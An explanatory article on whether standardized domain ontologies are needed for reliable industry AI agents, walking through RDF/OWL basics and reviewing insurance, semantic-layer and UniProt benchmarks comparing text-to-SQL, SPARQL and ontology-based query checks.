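# Standardized domain ontologies and the reliability of industry AI agents

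## What a domain ontology is, and what the precondition claim says

A domain ontology is a formal, machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a field, the relations between them, and the rules they obey. In insurance, these things include policies, claims and customers; in a hospital, they include diagnoses, drugs and test results. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the study of being, but computer scientists use it for something they build for a purpose. Gruber (2009), in *Ontology (Definition)*, traces the technical sense to a much-cited phrase from the early 1990s, "explicit specification of a conceptualization". In practice, that means a vocabulary of classes and relations, with formal limits on how people may combine them.

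Ontologies have become an active topic because of AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as database queries or code over several steps to complete a task. An agent at an insurer may have access to every table the company owns and still lack the information it needs to interpret them. MIT Sloan's *Why a semantic layer is pivotal to your AI strategy* points out that different systems label the same customers or products differently. The agent's answers can then be plausible but wrong. Many vendors, consultants and researchers therefore make the precondition claim, which is that an industry must settle its ontology before anyone can trust agents in it.

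### From a word list to a knowledge graph

An insurer might use the words "policy", "claim" and "agent" every day. "Agent" needs clarifying because here it means a person who sells policies, and the same company may also run AI agents.

A terminology, which is a controlled list of concepts with codes, with or without formal definitions, deals with this. One code might stand for the insurance agent, with "producer" as a synonym, and another for the software. SNOMED CT, a medical terminology, has over 350,000 clinical concepts. Talisman (2026), in *Ontologies, Context Graphs, and Semantic Layers*, illustrates the benefit with SNOMED CT, where "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" lead to the same concept, classified under ischemic heart disease.

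A schema is the declared structure of a particular database: its tables, fields and types. The insurer's `policy` table might have a column `agent_id` whose values match rows in an `agent` table. The schema doesn't show whether the agent sold the policy or only looks after it now, though someone in the IT department knows.

An ontology expresses that knowledge in a form software can use. It has the classes Policy, Claim and Agent, a relation `soldByAgent` that runs from policies to agents, and rules about the classes and the relation. It can leave out `agent_id`. Gruber argues that such identifiers are artifacts of database design and don't refer to anything in the business itself, which is why one ontology can cover several databases with different designs.

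Adding the actual policies and people to the ontology produces a knowledge graph, which holds data as statements that link two things by a named relation. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, compares the ontology to a blueprint and the knowledge graph to the same blueprint filled with a company's data. The semantic layer is somewhere below the ontology on this ladder. It contains an organisation's own definitions of its metrics and tables, and it sits between users and the database. The insurer's semantic layer would hold its formula for the loss ratio, for example. Some semantic layers also generate the database queries.

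The boundaries of the term are blurry. Gruber allows that even a plain glossary can act as an ontology for a simple search service, but the argument about AI agents is mostly about stricter ontologies.

### Triples, rules and queries

Here is a fragment of the insurer's knowledge graph, in a notation that follows the standards of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C):

```
:P17          :soldByAgent      :Ruiz .
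:HomePolicy   rdfs:subClassOf   :Policy .
:soldByAgent  rdfs:domain       :Policy .
:soldByAgent  rdfs:range        :Agent .
:Policy       owl:disjointWith  :Agent .
```

Each line is a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. The top line records the fact that Ruiz sold policy P17. The next line is part of a class hierarchy and lets software infer that every HomePolicy is also a Policy. The domain of `soldByAgent` is the class its subjects belong to, and the range is the class its objects belong to. Disjointness means that nothing can be both a policy and an agent.

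By default, a reasoner (software that draws logical conclusions from triples) uses domain and range to infer what type a thing is, though newcomers tend to read them as prohibitions. If a clerk enters a sale backwards, so that Ruiz is `soldByAgent` P17, the reasoner will conclude that Ruiz is a policy. It can detect the error only because the top line already makes Ruiz an agent and the bottom line rules out being both. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Schema* (2026) lets each application decide whether to use a range to infer new facts or to find errors in the data.

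Now a question: which policies did Ruiz sell? In SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables, the query is

```
SELECT p.policy_id
FROM policy p JOIN agent a ON p.agent_id = a.agent_id
WHERE a.name = 'Ruiz';
```

and in SPARQL, the standard language for graphs of triples, it is

```
SELECT ?number WHERE {
  ?policy :soldByAgent ?who .
  ?who :name "Ruiz" .
  ?policy :policyNumber ?number .
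}
```

Words with a question mark are blanks, and the database returns every way of filling them that matches its triples. Whoever writes the SQL must know that `agent_id` is the right column to join on and that it records the seller, whereas the SPARQL query names the relation. A column called `sold_by_agent_id` would convey much of this information, so some of the benefit comes from careful naming and not from logic. The insurer can use SPARQL without moving its data, because mappings can translate between the ontology and the existing tables.

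### When a fact is missing

Suppose the graph also contains a policy P18 with no `soldByAgent` triple, and we want to know whether an agent sold it. Many database systems take a closed-world reading, under which anything absent from the data is false, so the answer is "no". OWL, the W3C's main ontology language, takes an open-world reading, under which something absent from the data may still be true, so the answer is "unknown".

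The difference is greater when there is a rule, such as one requiring every policy to have a selling agent. Given this rule and P18, an OWL reasoner finds no error. It infers that some agent sold P18 and that the graph doesn't record who. A closed-world check with the same rule flags P18 as faulty.

In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) favour the open reading as the default for large, incomplete data. When an application needs complete records, they use "shapes", templates of what a record must contain, so that software can test the graph against them. They also describe a compromise that treats only some of the data as complete. If a customer asks an AI agent whether she has any open claims and the graph holds none, the agent can safely answer "no" only when the claims data is complete. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent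 Memory Management*, Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026) therefore want agents to store negative facts explicitly, such as failed actions and options they have excluded.

An ontology is a convention, so logic cannot settle which one is right. Hogan and colleagues give the example of the word "event". The Olympics counts as an event in an ontology that allows an event several venues and starting times, but not in one that allows only one of each. Two insurers could similarly differ over whether a renewal creates a new policy or extends the old one, and the difference might cause no trouble until somebody had to add up both companies' policies. Hogan and colleagues conclude that an ontology's usefulness depends on how many people agree on it and how consistently they adopt it, which is the starting point of the case for industry standards.

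### Four places to put an ontology in an agent

The easiest place to put an ontology is the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes Foundation AgenticOS, a commercial platform with which Tuan is affiliated. The platform turns definitions of roles, industry concepts and workflows into ordinary prose and, by default, inserts up to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of it into the prompt. Nothing forces the model to follow the definitions. *Structure Is Not Grounding*, an essay in the newsletter Semantically Speaking, argues that giving the model another document to read misses the point of a formal ontology, which is to leave less meaning for the model to invent as it runs.

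The ontology can also supply the terms for database queries. In text-to-SQL, a model writes a query directly from a question and the database schema. A model given the ontology can instead write a SPARQL query in the ontology's terms, which mappings then translate for the database tables. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, use this method with an insurance database. Both were at data.world, which sells a product built on the method.

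They also use the ontology to check the model's queries. Their software extracts the triple patterns from a query and compares them with the ontology, without using a language model. In their insurance ontology, a claim is against a coverage detail, and the coverage detail has a policy. Models often skip the middle step and link the claim directly to the policy, apparently from general knowledge of insurance. The check finds a Policy where the range requires a PolicyCoverageDetail, and returns a sentence describing the mismatch so that the model can rewrite the query. After three failed repairs, the system returns "unknown".

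The method treats two classes as disjoint unless the ontology makes one a subclass of the other. OWL does not justify this assumption, and Allemang and Sequeda acknowledge that it is a shortcut. The method also cannot detect when a valid query answers the wrong question. If the user asks for the claims on Ruiz's policies and the model writes a valid query for the policies themselves, the query violates nothing in the ontology.

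Finally, an ontology can help limit what an agent may do. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "operational envelope" for each agent, which includes the actions it is authorized to take, the parts of the ontology it may reason about, and the regulations that bind its decisions. On Tuan and Sanyal's platform, the ontology filters the tools an agent can see, and sensitive operations require human approval. Thoughtworks cautions that a rule in an ontology is enforced only when deterministic software checks each action against it. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that current enterprise systems, including theirs, constrain a model's inputs much more than its outputs, so an agent can receive perfect context and still break a rule.

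### The precondition claim, in four parts

Proponents state the claim strongly. Allemang and Sequeda call investment in semantics and ontologies "prerequisites" for higher accuracy, and later "preconditions". Tzitzikas and colleagues conclude in a joint statement that "dependable AI agents require explicit semantics, explicitly managed memory and explicit assurance". Huawei supported the summit that produced the statement, and Huawei staff are among the signatories. The advisory firm Forrester warns in *Build Meaning Before Machines* that agents without explicit context guess, and so get joins wrong and misread metrics. The consultancy BCG describes ontology as the "missing layer" of enterprise data in *Your AI Won't Scale Without a Shared Language*. All of these sources except the summit's academics have software or advice to sell in this area.

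Four different propositions run together in such statements:

1. An ontology helps: the same agent does better with one than without.
2. It must be formal: plain-language definitions with the same content would not do as well.
3. It must be an industry standard, meaning one that a recognised body maintains for the whole industry: a company's own would not be enough.
4. It must come first: nobody should trust an agent that a company deploys before the ontology exists.

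Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. An experiment that runs an agent with and without an ontology can show whether the ontology helps, but not whether a well-written page of notes would have helped as much. Allemang and Sequeda measure a gain in accuracy and then write about prerequisites, but to show that something is a prerequisite, one has to show that the alternatives fail.

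Support for the four parts is also uneven. Talisman argues for formality because a semantic layer can record how to calculate revenue, but only an ontology, with its explicit relations, lets software infer something new about the customers and products behind the figure. On industry standards, BCG cites health care, where SNOMED CT, LOINC (for laboratory tests) and RxNorm (for drugs) give hospitals and insurers common terms. But it advises companies to start with one business domain and own the ontology themselves, and it concedes that not every use needs one. Forrester argues for meaning first, but thinks most organisations are unready for a knowledge graph and should start with a semantic layer. Tzitzikas and colleagues recommend adopting an ontology when the gain in quality exceeds the cost of building and maintaining it, a test that a precondition would not normally have to pass. The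 full claim, with all four parts, is hard to find in any of these documents, although the slogans suggest it.

### What "trustworthy" means here

For testing the claim, an agent counts as trustworthy to the extent that it is accurate, fails visibly and gives traceable answers. Accuracy is the share of its answers or actions that are right. An agent fails visibly when it says "I don't know", refuses or gives a warning instead of confidently giving a wrong figure, as when Allemang and Sequeda's system returns "unknown". An answer is traceable if a person can follow it back to the records, definitions and steps behind it.

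An ontology might improve one of these without affecting another. A check that replaces wrong answers with "unknown" makes failures visible but doesn't increase the number of right answers. Storing the source and date of every fact makes both right and wrong answers traceable. An answer can also follow every rule in the ontology and still be false, because the rules exclude only what is impossible. For example, the rules may allow the answer that Ruiz sold P17 even if a colleague sold it.

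### Three positions

The ontology-first position is older than language models. In 2001, an article on the "Semantic Web" imagined software agents that would book a parent's medical appointments by reading formal descriptions on clinics' web pages. Lassila and Hendler, who co-wrote that article, returned to the idea 25 years later with Hogan in *Unrethinking the Semantic Web*. They now think it is too optimistic to build such agents purely from formal knowledge, or to build them purely from neural networks and then trust them with health care decisions. Today's advocates mostly want to combine the two, with the ontology in place before the agent is used. Their best argument is that a general model has no access to a company's private rules. Thoughtworks gives the example of a haulier whose drivers need a particular customs clearance for international routes. Employees know the rule, and it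 is reflected in policy documents and departmental habits, but it isn't recorded in a form that a machine can reason over.

Thoughtworks itself draws a different lesson from that example and takes the second position, that definitions should be local and written as needed. It recommends building the smallest semantic structure that solves the problem at hand. Before anyone models a class, the business should name the exact questions it cannot answer today and tie each one to a decision or a sum of money. The result will often be a semantic layer and good documentation rather than a full ontology. On this view, full ontologies are worth building in fewer cases, such as for questions that run through many linked records or rules that software must check automatically. Part of the reason is cost, since a model of the business goes out of date unless someone keeps paying to maintain it.

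The third position is that capable models can infer meaning from data and documents. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) describe a good example in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*. The agent serves a platform with 70,000 datasets, many of them nearly alike. It reads past queries, internal documents and especially the code that produces each table, on the principle that the code contains assumptions that no schema records. It shows its assumptions and steps with each answer and links to the underlying results, which makes its answers easy to trace. It has no formal ontology, but it still draws on meanings that people have supplied, through descriptions that experts wrote by hand, official definitions of key metrics, and corrections that users have saved. Xu and colleagues explain how they test the agent's accuracy but publish no scores.

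Much of the disagreement is about where the meaning of a company's terms and rules is recorded, if it is recorded at all. If it is already in the code and documents, a capable model can read it there. For example, a model could find the haulier's customs rule in its policy documents, to the extent that they state it. A model can't read what exists only in people's heads or in a department's habits, so somebody will have to write that down, though a sentence in a shared document might work as well as an axiom in OWL.

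## An insurance database: questions asked with and without an ontology

Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) ran an experiment that is often cited in the argument over ontologies and AI. In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, they asked the language model GPT-4 the same questions about an insurance database, once with the database's table definitions and once with an ontology. GPT-4 got 16.7% of the answers right with the table definitions and 54.2% with the ontology. All three worked at data.world, and their paper ends by telling companies to invest in a data catalog with a knowledge graph architecture, the kind of product data.world sells. Other companies have since rerun part of the test with newer models, so results on some of the same questions can be compared from 2023 to 2026.

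### The 2023 experiment

The database is based on an industry-standard data model for property and casualty insurance, created by the Object Management Group (OMG), a standards body. Sequeda and colleagues took 13 of the model's 199 tables, on subjects such as claims, policies, premiums and catastrophes, and put a couple of rows of sample data in each.

The researchers wrote 43 questions and sorted them on two scales. A question is simple if it asks for a list, such as all claims with their opening and closing dates, and complex if it needs arithmetic, such as the average time to settle a claim. The second scale is the number of tables the answer draws on, with four as the dividing line.

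The SQL prompt contained the table definitions, the question and an instruction to return only a query. The other prompt had an OWL ontology in place of the table definitions and asked for SPARQL. Software from data.world then translated the SPARQL into SQL, using a mapping from the ontology to the tables, so both kinds of query ran on the same data. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the result of a human expert's query. Column order and headings didn't matter, but a missing column made the answer wrong. The team repeated the runs over about three weeks and averaged the scores.

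| Type of question | Number | SQL | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, up to four tables | 12 | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Complex, up to four tables | 11 | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Simple, more than four tables | 10 | 0% | 35.7% |
| Complex, more than four tables | 10 | 0% | 38.5% |
| All | 43 | 16.7% | 54.2% |

On questions that needed more than four tables, GPT-4 wrote no correct SQL queries in any run. The knowledge graph scores are much better, but an insurer still couldn't rely on a system that gets almost half of its answers wrong.

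Sequeda and colleagues also read the failed queries. In SQL, GPT-4 invented columns, filtered on values that weren't in the database and joined tables incorrectly. In SPARQL, it took the wrong path through the ontology or used a relation backwards, but the researchers found no invented classes or relations. They couldn't explain the difference, because the two prompts had the same structure.

### What changed between the two prompts

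The prompts differed in more than their format. Consider one of the simple questions, which asks for all policies and the agents who sold them. The database has no table of agents. It has a table that links people to policies and gives each person a role code, and a correct query looks like this:

```
SELECT p.policy_number, r.party_identifier
FROM policy p JOIN agreement_party_role r
  ON r.agreement_identifier = p.policy_identifier
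WHERE r.party_role_code = 'AG';
```

`party_role_code` uses `AG` for an agent and `PH` for a policyholder. Neither code appears in the table definitions, which show only that the column holds up to 20 characters. Even a model that writes excellent SQL could not determine the codes from those definitions, so it might reasonably search for `'Agent'` and get no results.

With the ontology, GPT-4 only had to write `?policy :soldByAgent ?agent`. The code `AG` is in the mapping rather than the ontology, and data.world's software applied it whenever a query used that relation. Nineteen of the 43 questions mention an agent or a policyholder. They include nine of the ten simple questions that need more than four tables, a group on which SQL scored zero.

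Somebody at data.world had also worked out many of the joins in advance and included them in the mapping. In the standard schema, the table for loss payments contains only an identifier, and the amounts are in another table. Loss reserves, expense payments and expense reserves work the same way. To list all four amounts for each claim, a SQL query has to join all of these tables, whereas a SPARQL query uses four relations with names like `hasLossPayment`.

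The experiment compares a model that has a bare schema with one that has a schema, an expert's knowledge of what the codes mean, and an expert's joins. This package helps a great deal, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from having the knowledge in OWL, because nobody gave the SQL prompt the same facts, for example as comments beside the columns. Sequeda and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the result could be called predictable, since the knowledge graph contains all the context a question needs, but reply that nobody had measured the size of the effect.

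The experiment complicates the case for standard ontologies, because the industry standard was the schema in the SQL prompt, while the ontology was data.world's own. That ontology had 11 classes and ten relations between them, and its header describes it as "inspired by" the OMG model. The result doesn't refute the case for standard ontologies, since a schema is not an ontology. But the standards body's tables were not enough by themselves, and a small local ontology and a mapping to one database closed much of the gap.

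Fitch and Kurtz (2026) came closer to the missing control in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, though they used brain-scan data instead of insurance data. At a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, they wrote an ontology for an archive of MRI experiments and used software to convert it into a SQL database. Each class became a table, each property a column, and each explanatory note a comment on a column. The SPARQL and SQL prompts therefore had the same names and notes, and the queries ran on the same data. The best model answered all 21 test questions in SPARQL and 12 of them (57%) in SQL.

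Format probably explains some of that gap. For example, an ontology can name a relation in both directions, whereas in SQL the model has to work out which table holds the link. But the comparison also favours SPARQL in several ways. Fitch and Kurtz developed the ontology and the questions together, testing and adjusting as they went. The SQL tables came from an automatic conversion, and the largest has 182 columns. Two of the questions are about the graph itself, such as which classes and properties it has, and SQL failed both. SPARQL's perfect score is the best result from 768 configurations, while SQL's best came from only 64. Fitch and Kurtz say that a relational schema designed by hand would probably narrow the gap.

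The results on wording are more informative because they show that much of what the model used was ordinary English inside the formal ontology. Removing the notes and labels from the ontology lowered the best SPARQL score from 100% to 81%, and removing the comments from the SQL schema lowered the SQL score from 57% to 43%. Replacing the readable names with generic ones, which left only the abstract structure, reduced SPARQL accuracy to 19% or less.

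### Checking and repairing the queries

The backwards relations and wrong paths in the 2023 SPARQL queries gave Allemang and Sequeda the idea for their Ontology-based Query Check, which compares a query with the ontology before anyone runs it. Their running example is a request for all the policies that an agent sold, for which a model writes:

```
SELECT ?agent ?policy WHERE {
  ?agent :soldByAgent ?policy .
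  ?agent rdf:type :Agent .
}
```

The first pattern is backwards because it has the policy selling the agent. Checking the query against the domain rule detects the error, because the rule requires the subject of `soldByAgent` to be a policy and the second pattern declares that `?agent` is an agent.

This rule depends on the second pattern. Models often omit such type declarations, and the software then has to infer the types from the rest of the query. The table below uses other properties from data.world's insurance ontology to show how each rule would catch the backwards pattern or a related mistake. The last column gives each rule's share of all errors the check found in the experiment.

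| Rule | What triggers it, alongside `?agent :soldByAgent ?policy` | Conflict | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double domain | `?agent :agentId ?id` | `?agent` would have to be both a policy and an agent | 37.5% |
| Domain range | `?policy :policyNumber ?n` | `?policy` is an agent in one pattern and a policy in the other | 22.8% |
| IRI output | `?policy` in the SELECT line | The user would see an internal identifier | 18.4% |
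| Subject output | `?agent` in the SELECT line | The same, because the subject of a triple is always an identifier | 11.9% |
| Domain | `?agent rdf:type :Agent` | The subject should be a policy | 4.7% |
| Incorrect property | `?agent :sellsPolicy ?policy` | The ontology has no such property | 4.3% |
| Range | `?policy rdf:type :Policy` | The object should be an agent | 0.4% |
| Double range | `?detail :hasPolicy ?policy` | `?policy` would have to be both an agent and a policy | under 0.1% |

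About 30% of the errors concerned the output, and the subject rule doesn't consult the ontology. The rule is still useful because it catches internal web-style identifiers, which don't help a business user who wants policy numbers. But some of the benefit of the "ontology check" is closer to that of formatting a report.

For this example, a good result from the repair step, called LLM Repair, would be:

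```
SELECT ?number ?id WHERE {
  ?policy :soldByAgent ?agent .
  ?policy :policyNumber ?number .
  ?agent  :agentId ?id .
}
```

The repair prompt contains the faulty query and the list of errors found, but neither the user's question nor the ontology. The model therefore has to guess that a property called `policyNumber` exists, and if it is wrong, the incorrect-property rule will reject the query. It also can't compare its new query with the user's question, so a repaired query could satisfy every rule but no longer answer the question.

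On the same benchmark, again with GPT-4, 42.88% of answers were right at the first attempt and 72.55% after repairs. Another 8% ended as "unknown", and the remaining 19.44% were wrong even though their queries had all passed the check. The error rate ranged from about 10% on simple questions with few tables to 31% on complex questions with many tables.

The size of the gain is hard to interpret for two reasons. The repair loop gives GPT-4 up to three more attempts, but Allemang and Sequeda didn't test it with three more attempts and no ontology, or with a similar loop for SQL. The first-attempt score is also lower than the 54.2% that the same prompt achieved in 2023. They don't explain the difference, but they count a first attempt as right only if the query also passed the check, so the score would be lower if the check rejected correct queries. Other researchers later tested the rules on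 a protein database.

### The same questions in 2026

A week after data.world published its results, dbt Labs tried some of the questions on its own product, the dbt Semantic Layer, which also generates the queries. It stores metrics, the dimensions by which people can group them, and the links between tables. If someone asks how many policies each agent has sold, the model selects a metric (number of policies) and a dimension (agent), and an engine named MetricFlow builds the SQL from the stored definitions. Query generation is deterministic, meaning that the same selection always produces the same query, and the model can't get a join wrong. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, call these definitions a "structured ontology". They are formal in the sense that software executes them, although they don't use OWL or a reasoner.

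dbt Labs' *Semantic Layer as the Data Interface for LLMs* took its eleven questions from only one of data.world's four groups, the complex questions that need few tables. The semantic layer could handle eight of them, and GPT-4 got 83% of those right. The other three needed longer chains of joins than MetricFlow could build. dbt Labs had also added plain-language notes to its definitions, and one of these notes moved several questions from 0% correct to 100%. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), who work at the semantic-layer company Cube, later raised accuracy on retail data by 17 to 23 percentage points with a plain-text document alone.

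dbt's overall scores aren't comparable with data.world's 16.7% and 54.2% because the question sets differ. They can be compared with data.world's results for the one matching group, which were 37.4% for SQL and 66.9% for the knowledge graph. dbt's 2023 figures over all eleven questions were 32.7% for SQL and 60.5% for the semantic layer, so the two companies' results from that year are fairly close. dbt has not run the 20 questions that need more than four tables, so its later figures don't show whether newer models can now answer them in SQL.

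In early 2026, Ganz and Perigaud, both at dbt Labs, ran the eleven questions again, 20 times each, with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex:

| Method and questions | GPT-4 (2023) | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL, eight covered questions | 26.9% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| Text-to-SQL, three uncovered questions | 48.3% | 70.0% | 100% |
| Text-to-SQL, all eleven | 32.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
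| Semantic layer, eight covered questions | 83.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Semantic layer, three uncovered questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Semantic layer, all eleven | 60.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |

Text-to-SQL accuracy on the raw schema almost doubled in a little over two years without any ontology. The overall gap between the methods shrank from about 28 points to eight, but it was still at least 37 points on the covered questions, meaning those the semantic layer could express. GPT-5.3-Codex answered all three uncovered questions correctly in every run.

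Ganz and Perigaud then asked a language model to make the smallest addition that would let the semantic layer answer all eleven questions. The model created three tables that join some of the existing ones in advance, and wrote definitions for them. With these additions, the semantic layer scored 98.2% with Sonnet and 100% with Codex. Text-to-SQL improved too, by 20 to 25 points, to 90.0% with Sonnet and 84.1% with Codex, because the models could now query the simpler tables. The semantic layer still scored 8 to 16 points higher than text-to-SQL.

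The testers wrote no code for this addition, which they made after finding out which questions failed. That counts somewhat against the idea that a complete ontology must come first. But this was an easy case, because the model had the eleven questions in advance, while a company doesn't know what its staff will ask next month.

Models don't always score 100% on covered questions either. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* reports a smaller comparison of several models at different levels of reasoning effort, with five runs per model. Most scored between 95% and 100% through the semantic layer, but Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model than Sonnet, scored about 87%.

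Others have reached 100% on these questions by different methods. Cube's *Semantic layers the missing piece for AI enabled analytics* reports this score for Delphi, a chat product that used definitions in Cube's own semantic layer. A more surprising result, from September 2026, used no hand-built definitions. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) describes a system from the software company Bodo that got all 220 runs right on the raw schema. Before anyone asks a question, the system records what each column contains, including its most common values. A language model turns these statistics into short descriptions, which the system stores in a graph with the links between tables. To answer a question, a model writes a query in PyDough, a small language that refers to this graph, and a compiler turns it into SQL.

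This method addresses the role codes directly, because a list of common values for `party_role_code` would contain `AG` and `PH`, and a model can guess what they stand for. Four of the eleven questions also need a link through a table missing from the schema, which the system had to recover from column names and data.

The comparison with dbt's text-to-SQL scores is uneven because Bodo's system makes about 11 model calls per question and chooses among several candidate answers. Its graph is also formal, so the result isn't evidence for plain text over formal definitions. The result does undercut the assumption that experts must write the definitions by hand, but eleven published questions over a few rows of data are a weak test of this, and company databases contain codes that no one could guess from their values.

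### Refusals, wrong numbers and wrong metrics

Accuracy scores count all failures equally, but some of the SQL errors that Sequeda and colleagues found in 2023 are harder for users to notice than others. If a query names a column that doesn't exist, the database returns an error. If it filters on a code that doesn't exist, the result is an empty table, which a manager might read as "this agent sold nothing". A wrong join can return figures that look normal. Suppose a policy has a premium of $1,200 and two claims. A query that joins premiums to claims before summing the premiums will produce two rows for that policy and count $2,400. Rumiantsau and Fokeev call this kind of failure "silent hallucination".

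When the system refuses a question, the user loses some time rephrasing it or asking an analyst. A plausible wrong number gives nobody a reason to check it, and it may end up in next year's prices. On the raw schema, the semantic layer was right 72.7% of the time with both newer models, and its failures were on three questions it could not express. Text-to-SQL was right 64.5% of the time, and its users would have had to find many of the errors themselves. The difference between a refusal and a wrong number matters more for an agent that carries out several steps, because it may act on the wrong number before anyone sees it.

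Refusing to answer can also mean losing correct answers. GPT-5.3-Codex used SQL to answer the three questions the semantic layer didn't cover, and got them right every time. But a user couldn't have known those answers were correct, because the model's SQL was right only about half the time on the other eight questions. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) notes that text-to-SQL has no built-in way to recognise a problematic join, so it attempts everything. Ganz and Perigaud recommend the semantic layer for figures that go to boards and auditors, and text-to-SQL for exploratory questions it doesn't cover. That seems sensible as long as the user can see which method produced an answer.

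They also write that the semantic layer "never silently returns wrong data", which is too strong. By their own account, the query is guaranteed to be correct only if the model picks the right metric and dimensions. The metric's definition must also match the one the user has in mind.

The insurance benchmark defines "total loss" in two ways. In one of data.world's questions, it means loss payments plus loss reserves (money set aside for losses not yet paid). Several others also include expense payments and expense reserves. The documentation for SLayer, a tool that imports dbt's definitions, shows that `total_loss_amount` in dbt's insurance project uses the narrower definition. Suppose a claim has $10,000 in loss payments, $5,000 in loss reserves, and $3,000 in expense payments and reserves combined. Someone who asks for the total loss and means all four amounts should get $18,000. If the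 model picks `total_loss_amount` because the name matches, MetricFlow builds a correct query for that metric and returns $15,000.

The query breaks no rule, so no error message appears and an ontology check wouldn't help. The benchmark avoids the problem by stating the definition in each question, which people at work seldom do. A careful system would notice the ambiguity and ask which loss the user means, but the language model has to make that judgment. *GROUND* (2026) tested semantic layers that enforce a company's rules on queries. The rules that software enforced held with every model and in every run, but whether the system recognised an undefined metric or decided to ask for clarification still depended on how capable the model was.

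## A protein database: an ontology as the checker of an agent's answers

A check on an agent's answers can pass a wrong answer, or it can flag a correct one and lead the agent to change it. When Allemang and Sequeda tested their ontology check on insurance questions, they reported how many answers were right after repairs, but not how often the check had flagged a correct query. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, measured both kinds of error on UniProt, a public protein database. They work at research institutes in Kraków with public funding, and registered their main comparisons before looking at any test answers.

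The test used Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that experts review. *Activities at the Universal Protein Resource (UniProt)* says that curators annotate Swiss-Prot records by hand, using the scientific literature and computational analyses they have evaluated. By 2018, according to *UniProt* (2018), they had written detailed annotations for over half a million proteins. The data is available as triples, with an OWL ontology that has classes such as Protein, Gene, Citation and Taxon (a group of organisms) and gives many relations a domain and a range. The ontology also declares seven pairs of classes disjoint, including Protein and Citation. This should be a favourable case for an expert-built ontology, because the same organisation publishes both the ontology and the data.

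### How the test worked

Seven language models answered 210 questions about UniProt, three times each, by writing and running SPARQL queries. Two were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and the other five were open-weight models. Orzechowski and colleagues generated the questions from seven templates, ranging from single lookups to questions that need joins, filters and counts. Every question came with a correct query, so software could mark each answer against that query's result. The 4,410 attempts produced 3,383 answers with a query that the checks could examine, and 15.5% of these answers were wrong.

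The researchers compared three kinds of ontology:

- The curated ontology is the one UniProt publishes, with no changes.
- The data-derived ontology is an automatic summary of the data. It records which classes and relations occur together, and it allows any combination that occurs at least five times.
- The model-written ontologies are the work of Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same summary and a sample of records. For some of them, the researchers masked the summary by replacing UniProt's names with meaningless ones, so that the model had less chance of recalling the published ontology.

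The same software turned each ontology into a set of checks. The checks test whether the ontology declares every term in a query, and whether the classes of the things the query refers to satisfy the ontology's domain, range and disjointness rules. They use a closed-world assumption, so a record that lacks the required class counts as an error. When a check flags an answer, the agent receives either a message naming the broken rule or a generic request to re-check. The agent then answers again, and that second answer is final.

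Orzechowski and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with an invented ontology. In it, only people have birth dates, no city is a person, and `birthPlace` links a person to a place. The data also includes city populations, but the ontology doesn't declare the relation between a city and its population.

| Question | Pattern in the agent's query | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | `:Dublin :birthDate ?d` | Catch: Dublin is a city, so it can't have a birth date |
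| What is the population of Dublin? | `:Dublin :population ?p` | False alarm: the query is right, but the ontology has no `population` |
| Who founded Dublin? | `?p :birthPlace :Dublin` | Miss: the query finds people born in Dublin, and every type fits |

The birth-date query would also return no rows when the agent ran it, which is enough to suggest that the query may be wrong. The researchers therefore compared every ontology with the simple rule of retrying whenever a query returns no rows, which requires no ontology.

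### Catches and false alarms on real answers

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that a check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. The last three columns of the table apply the measured rates to 1,000 answers, of which 250 are wrong.

| Check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
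|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry on empty results | 2.5% | 0.1% | 6 | 1 | 89% |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 47 | 126 | 27% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 21 | 26 | 44% |
| Model-written, masked | 5.0% | 1.8% | 13 | 14 | 48% |

The curated check flags 18.9% of the 250 wrong answers (about 47) and 16.8% of the 750 correct ones (126). Of these 173 flagged answers, 27% are wrong, compared with 25% if answers were flagged at random. The check misses the other 203 wrong answers. In the study itself, where a smaller share of answers were wrong, 17.1% of the answers the curated check flagged were wrong, compared with 15.5% for random flagging. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

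The data-derived and masked ontologies give more reliable warnings, but very few of them. Each misses more than nine in ten wrong answers, so a pass from either gives a user little reassurance.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. In the study, the agent usually kept its correct answer after one. With the specific message, retries corrected 28.3% of the wrong answers that the curated check had flagged and made 1.0% of the flagged correct answers wrong. In the example of 1,000 answers, retries would correct about 13 answers and spoil about one, raising the number of correct answers from 750 to about 762. This would take 173 retries, and the median retry used about 66,000 tokens and took 46 seconds. Withholding every flagged answer would be much worse, because it would remove 126 correct answers along with 47 wrong ones.

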